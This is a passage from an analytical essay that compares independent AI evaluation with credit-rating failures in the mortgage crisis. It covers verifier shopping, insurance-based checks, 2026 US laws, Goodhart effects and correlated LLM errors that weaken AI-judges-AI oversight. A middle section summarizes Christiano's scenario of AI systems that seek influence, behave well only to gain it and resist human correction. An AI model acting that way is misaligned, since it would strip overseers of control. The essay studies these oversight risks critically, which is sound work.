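None of the four changes makes the evaluator more lenient, so the simulation models something closer to rating shopping than to catering, though the evidence from CDOs was strongest for catering. It also leaves out reputation, which might restrain the evaluator.

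The main experiment in the same paper tested a common remedy for gaming, which is to keep the test questions secret. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning. Its public version mostly measured medical knowledge, but the secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had already worked hard to improve, so scores rose without anyone being more satisfied. The simulation can't show whether real secret tests differ from public ones in this way.

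### The case for licensed verifiers

Many proposals for overseeing AI would give an official role to private evaluators, such as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government would license or approve to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. In most versions, developers would choose and pay their own IVO.

Clark, then at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, made an influential case for this kind of system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that governments can't match the money and talent companies put into AI. In 2017, Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. A market for regulation would give skilled people a reason to invent better ways to oversee AI.

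In this scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every company must hire one. The regulators decide how to reach the outcomes and compete on cost and efficiency. The government tests their results and can suspend or revoke their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing by being less strict.

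Clark and Hadfield call the rating agencies "a cautionary tale" for this proposal and draw three lessons from them. First, someone must oversee the private regulators. The SEC gave certain agencies official status in the 1970s without supervising them directly, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or methods. Second, governments should protect competition, and limit market shares if necessary, because two firms dominated the ratings market. Third, a threat to revoke a licence must be believable. So many rules depended on ratings that regulators could not easily have done without a major agency.

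The first lesson is sound, but it depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. It can count car accidents, but for catastrophes that have not happened it would have to judge the verifiers by another proxy. The second lesson is more doubtful, since competition from Fitch seems to have made corporate ratings more lenient. More competitors help only if leniency costs them more than it earns them.

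Clark and Hadfield's best working example is an international programme for medical devices, in which private firms audit manufacturers and government regulators observe some of the audits. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say whether the programme had made devices safer.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

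Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects competition between IVOs to lower standards. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can look for a lenient one. A licensing authority could punish leniency, but only if it had enough expertise to question the IVO's technical judgments. Weil points out that a government with that much expertise would have little need for IVOs.

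Clark and Hadfield partly answer this by arguing that supervising five or ten private regulators should be easier than supervising a thousand companies, and that competitors might report each other for cheating. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so adding IVOs might not reduce the number of firms the government has to watch. Clark and Hadfield concede that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

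Concern for their reputations might keep IVOs strict. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews why this often fails for auditors and rating agencies. Outsiders may be unable to tell that a gatekeeper made a mistake, one client's fees may be worth more to the gatekeeper than its reputation, and reputations are hard to value in a boom. The first problem is worse for AI, because there is no record of defaults to expose the mistake.

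### What has become law

By October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American legislation, several states had passed laws on independent AI evaluation, but Congress had not.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law (September 2026) | Requires a state agency to set criteria for approving IVOs by January 2028; no developer has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Law (September 2026) | Creates a register that AI auditors must join by 2029 |
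| Illinois SB 315 | Law (July 2026) | Requires large developers to have yearly independent audits for catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law (May 2026) | Sets up a trial of up to five IVOs, which developers may choose to use |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law (April 2026) | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced (December 2025) | Would create a voluntary licence for IVOs |
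| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced (July 2026) | Would require licensed IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months |

Only Illinois requires developers to be audited, and those audits have not begun, so it is too early to tell whether developers will pick lenient verifiers under any of these laws. Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the developers, and much will depend on how the state applies that phrase to an auditor that earns fees from them.

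California's law allows the arrangement that worries Weil. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition would rule out the small cancellation fees that CDO arrangers paid after an unwelcome preliminary rating. But it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different IVO next time, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment the developer disliked.

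Passing an audit also brings less legal protection than it would have under an early version of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification would have created a presumption, which a plaintiff could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier.

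### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify their systems. Insurers would have reason to estimate risk accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they charge too much. An insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO or pay an outside evaluator, who would then answer to someone with money at stake. Premiums would also put a price on risk, which AI testing does not do.

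Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt.

The proposal works less well for the largest risks, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm and a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion. The expected harm is $110 million a year. An insurer that can pay at most $5 billion would expect to pay only $15 million a year, because others would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. A precaution that costs $10 million and halves the chance of catastrophe would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save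 the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

Weil proposes several additions to deal with this. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Weil argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, also make catastrophes less likely.

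Another objection is that having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgment, as AIG, itself an insurer, showed with its swaps on CDOs. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough and says insurers also need adequate capital and customers who share the losses.

Clark and Hadfield note that insurance regulation has also relied on ratings. American insurers can still hold less capital when a private rating is too high, so they gain from generous ratings, whereas an insurer of AI developers would lose from a generous safety assessment.

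That advantage could disappear if regulators used the same assessments to set insurers' capital. Weil says the government would only need to set a minimum level of coverage and check that insurers were solvent, without judging which models are safe. But to know whether an insurer has enough capital, regulators must estimate how much its policies could cost. If they based that estimate on evaluators' scores, an insurer could hold less capital when the scores were generous, and would again have a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

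### Safeguards for independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors whom developers might still be paying. An auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and auditing firms should not mix audits with consulting. People should wait before moving from an auditor to a developer, or the reverse. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

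Several of these proposals go further than the American reforms of rating agencies after 2008.

| | Rating agencies after 2008 | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Issuers | Possibly developers at first, but with an urgent search for alternatives such as insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by regulators |
| Who checks the assessors | An SEC office that inspects them yearly but, according to Clark and Hadfield, can't bring enforcement cases itself | A body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation |
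| What the assessors see | The issuer's data, plus certificates from firms that checked the loans | Confidential records, the model's inner workings and interviews with staff |
| If information is missing | No general duty to assume the worst | The auditor draws a negative conclusion if the company refuses access without a good reason |

European reforms went further than American ones in some respects. Langenbucher notes that the European Union required some rotation of rating agencies and made them liable for ratings they got wrong intentionally or through gross negligence. Others have proposed strict liability for financial gatekeepers, which would apply even if they were careful. Langenbucher opposes extending this to AI and prefers accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods.

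Some safeguards will be hard to apply because the industry is small. In other fields, auditors may be considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent, and there may not be that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or other kinds of clients. They also estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of the most capable systems full-time.

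They hoped for progress on alternative ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. California's law, passed in September, instead lets the company being assessed pay its auditor.

Even an evaluator funded entirely by a charity would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may soften its findings to avoid losing access to the next model. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already arisen. They recommend that an impartial authority make binding decisions about access. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

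## What changes when AI systems do the optimizing at each step?

People did almost all the optimizing in the mortgage chain. They had limited time to look for weaknesses in a rating model, and some of them noticed when the numbers stopped making sense. Companies can now hand much of this work to AI systems.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that using AI systems to optimize measurable proxies could slowly lead people to lose control of their institutions. He starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign can try many messages and see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use trial and error to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can soon tell whether he decided well.

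Organizations already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might hide crime instead of preventing it. For a while people would notice such problems and improve the measures. As the economy became more complex, they would need AI systems to do this, and would have to train those systems on measurable goals too. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

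Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only when doing so helps them gain it. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems stop doing their jobs at once and people can't regain control.

Others have since developed the gradual version. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes Kulveit and colleagues' account of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI systems outperform them. The paper criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

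### Would anyone let this happen?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disputes nearly every step of the gradual scenario in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He thinks an AI system would need broad reasoning ability to hide crime from people trying to uncover it, and that a system that capable could also learn to pursue vaguer goals, as people do when they follow spoken instructions. Christiano replied that the system might fully understand what it was doing, but developers would still choose among systems by trial and error, using results they could measure. Both treat it as an open question whether good behaviour on measurable tasks would carry over to other tasks.

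Ngo also expects organizations that chase poor measures to suffer for it, and governments to stop anything seriously harmful. In the mortgage chain, both happened late. Careless lenders prospered for years before many of them failed, and the Federal Reserve restricted them only after the subprime market had collapsed.

The economist Robin Hanson objects on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long modeled what happens when someone hires an agent they can't fully observe. These models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the employer's losses in them tend to be modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who has to hire advisers, and doubts that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off.

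In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson reply that this research neither contradicts Christiano nor reveals much about the scenario. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the employer reasoned less well than the agent. Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce contracts, an assumption Stuart Armstrong questioned for advanced AI in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Carlier and Davidson think people would quickly stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to a contract. The mortgage chain gives some reason to doubt this, since investors learned how little New Century's promises were worth only after the company went bankrupt.

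Another objection comes from the history of optimization. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes how George Dantzig invented a fast method for solving certain planning problems in the late 1940s and used it to design his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he ruled out vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a diet by common sense. Dantzig was safe because he could see that the answers were absurd, but an investor looking at an AAA tranche of a CDO had no such warning, because an overrated security looks much like a sound one.

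### How far the mortgage case reaches

The mortgage case supports the early steps of Christiano's argument much better than the later ones.

| Step in the argument | What happened with mortgages |
|---|---|
| Organizations favour goals they can measure | Lenders, securitizers and banks all did |
| Pressure on a measure separates it from its goal | This happened, most clearly with CDO ratings, though honest mistakes contributed |
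| Nobody can identify a clear point of failure | Defaults and bankruptcies made the failure obvious by 2007 |
| AI makes the separation worse | No evidence |
| People can no longer repair the measures | People made repairs, though late |
| AI systems seek influence and resist correction | No evidence |

Two things limited the damage in the mortgage chain. Missed payments eventually showed up in the accounts, whatever the borrower's credit score, and the government was outside the chain and could lend money and change the rules. Christiano's worst outcomes require people to lose both kinds of protection, and the mortgage case can't show how likely that is.

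Nobody seems to have documented a chain of AI-run measures failing as a whole. Experiments have tested only single links, so estimates of the risk to a whole chain have to rely on how AI systems differ from the people they replace.

### Searching harder for a measure's weaknesses

An analyst choosing loans to suit a rating model might compare a few hundred, while an AI system could compare millions. Whether the extra search helps depends on the errors in the measure. Let the measure be *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error, and suppose a buyer accepts only items that score above a cutoff *m*.

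If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, large errors are so rare that a very high score usually means a good item. At high cutoffs, each extra point on the cutoff raises the average goal by

Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)) points.

If the error varies a quarter as much as the goal, the gain is 0.8 of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the goal also keeps rising when the goal and the error are normally distributed and correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

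Heavy-tailed errors, a few of which are enormous, can undo this gain. Suppose half of all loans are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The scoring error is always at least 0.1, and it exceeds any larger number *x* with probability (0.1/*x*)³. An error above 1 therefore occurs once in 1,000 loans, and an error above 2 once in 8,000. To pass a cutoff of *m*, a bad loan needs an error above *m* and a good loan needs one above *m* − 1. For cutoffs of 1.1 or more, the share of accepted loans that are good is

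1 / (1 + ((*m* − 1)/*m*)³).

At a cutoff of 1.1 this is 99.9 percent. As the cutoff rises further, the one-point advantage of a good loan matters less relative to the error needed to pass.

| Cutoff | Loans scored for each one accepted | Share of accepted loans that are good | Share if errors on bad loans are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 240 | 96% | 77% |
| 2 | 1,800 | 89% | 50% |
| 3 | 12,000 | 77% | 30% |
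| 10 | 840,000 | 58% | 15% |

(The second column assumes that good and bad loans have the same errors. Otherwise more bad loans pass, so the buyer scores fewer loans for each one accepted.)

A buyer who scores 240 loans for each one purchased does well, but a buyer who scores 840,000 does little better than choosing at random. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would typically be much larger, but more than 99.9 percent of the accepted loans would be good at any of these levels of selection.

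In the third column, too much searching only takes the buyer back towards the 50 percent that random choice would give. The buyer can do worse than random only if the errors depend on the goal, as in the last column. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that, in the most extreme case of this kind it considers, the average value of the goal can fall without limit as the cutoff rises. Loan files could plausibly have such errors, because the weakest borrowers gain most from exaggerating.

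The same paper simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure gave the user's original tastes ten times too much weight, so it underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, where the highest score was 56,539.

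A measure can also fail because it leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two good things, *x* and *y*, where we care about their total. Resources are limited, so 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* can be at most 20, and neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. Someone who measures only *x* will push it to about 4.25 and let *y* fall to zero. If they started with 3 of each, the total drops from 6 to 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimizing an incomplete measure can still raise the total.

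Setting a minimum for the quantity nobody measures would help. In Neth's example, a rule that kept *y* at 2 or more would leave a total of 6. The American requirement that lenders check a borrower's ability to repay works similarly.

Real AI training can produce the same rise and fall. Neth cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, who trained AI systems against a simplified measure of reward and found that optimizing it too hard eventually made true performance worse. Little is known about how often measures in lending or AI testing have heavy-tailed errors, because finding out requires a good independent record of how well the goal was met.

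Speed is a separate problem. Researchers judged the old default models by how many borrowers defaulted within two years. A lender that let an AI system adjust its criteria every week would make about a hundred changes before the first loans were two years old.

### What the loan officer knew

Replacing loan officers with AI could remove the soft information that used to keep bad loans out. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies see the output of their AI systems but overlook its dependence on human review, training and institutional knowledge, though the paper offers this more as a warning than as a measured result. Mortgages provide more direct evidence. Default models underestimated risk when they relied on data from loans made under closer screening, and an AI system trained on the same records could make the same mistake.

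AI could also collect soft information. A system that can hold a conversation can call an applicant's employer and record what the employer says. Whether lenders lose this information therefore depends partly on whether they ask for it.

Many companies plan to have people handle the difficult cases, which works only if the AI system explains what makes them difficult. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) of the Spanish bank Santander tested this with invented banking cases. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model, a written policy and 300 cases with details such as a risk score, the amount of money involved and any warning flags. The model could approve a case, approve it with conditions, decline it, escalate it or defer it for further review.

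When the model had only the written policy to guide it, it gave too little useful information in 27 percent of its deferrals. A typical explanation was "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation". This technically follows the policy, but the reviewer can't learn from it what is missing or what would settle the case. The model also changed its decision in a third of cases when the researchers reordered the details and softened the language about risk.

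The researchers then added fixed rules outside the model, including one that declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9. Empty deferrals fell to 7 percent, and the share of correct decisions rose from 42 to 91 percent. But the fixed rules decided about a third of the cases, and their deferrals used templates that received perfect marks by design. About 41 percent of the deferrals the model still wrote were empty, so the rules hadn't improved the model's own explanations. The correct answers also came from a scoring rule that used some of the same figures as the fixed rules, which probably made the fixed rules look more accurate than they would be on real cases.

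Even with the fixed rules, only 39 percent of decisions were correct when information was removed from the files, although just 9 percent of deferrals were empty. A bank that judged the system by the quality of its explanations would have thought it was working well. A program tested for empty explanations by looking for specific details and signs of reasoning in the text, so the test was itself a proxy. A model trained to pass it could learn to include those features without helping the reviewer.

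This was one older model handling invented cases. The experiment also tested a single link, with no second system using the decisions as inputs.

### When the models make the same mistakes

Suppose a lender, a securitizer and a rating agency all use AI to check loan files. The three checks may all miss the same problems, so they may add less safety than they seem to. Two studies from 2025 measured how similar language models' mistakes are.

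Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

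Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if they are unrelated, so simple agreement exaggerates their similarity. The adjusted measure is

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

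The similarity score is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity was higher among the more capable models, and harder questions explained little of this increase.

Similar models also give each other better marks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was judging averaged 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges, but a significant relation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model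 had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

These shared errors matter for the same reason as default correlation. Suppose that two AI systems each miss 10 percent of falsified loan files. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

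0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9.

Suppose two AI systems check the same loans and each misses 10 percent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of bad loans get past both checks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6 percent do. A rating agency that assumed independence would overestimate how much protection the second check gave.

The leaderboard figures can't directly replace *ρ* in this formula. The 60 percent is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Goel and colleagues' measure is closer because it also reflects how often models are wrong on the same questions.

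A fixed set of test questions also can't show how models' errors would coincide after a sudden change in conditions, so the errors could be more correlated in a crisis than researchers measure in normal conditions. The CDO analysts at UBS had a similar problem when they estimated default correlation from past market data.

Using different models may not help much. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors.

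In a related simulation, employers hired better people when they used the latest models than when they used a random mix, even though the latest models made more similar mistakes. Greater accuracy can outweigh some loss of variety, which gives a single lender good reason to choose the best model available. But if every lender does so, their remaining mistakes are more likely to coincide. Both studies used models available by early 2025, so they don't show whether today's much stronger models make similar errors.

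### Checking every file

AI could also remove one of the mortgage chain's worst weaknesses, which was that buyers checked only a small sample of the loans. Ngo argues more broadly that an automated economy could be easier to understand than ours because people could track far more of it.

In the earlier example based on Clayton's figures, a bank checked only a tenth of the 1,000 loans on offer, and 27 percent of the loans it bought were defective. If an AI system checked all 1,000 to the same standard, 280 would fail. A bank that still accepted 39 percent of failed loans would buy 109 of these and return 171. Of the 829 loans it bought, 13 percent would be defective, about half the earlier share, even though the bank was no stricter.

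The improvement would shrink if lenders offered the returned loans to other banks. If each bank accepts 39 percent of the failed loans it sees, lenders will sell 77 percent of them within three attempts. The system may also miss some defects. Three independent systems that each miss 10 percent would together miss only one defect in 1,000, but three banks using the same system could miss the full 10 percent.

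Cheaper checks don't give a lender a reason to act on the results. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, a lender lost $800,000 by calling employers before selling its loans. The calls cost $200,000, and the other $600,000 was income from loans it no longer made. If an AI system made the calls for free, the lender would still lose that $600,000 by turning those applicants away.

The buyer, however, could have an AI system make the phone calls before paying for the loans. The buyer would then no longer need to trust the lender's word and could pass the recordings to the next buyer, which would turn soft information into hard information. Once those recordings affected the price of a loan, borrowers and brokers would have a reason to coach whoever answered the phone.
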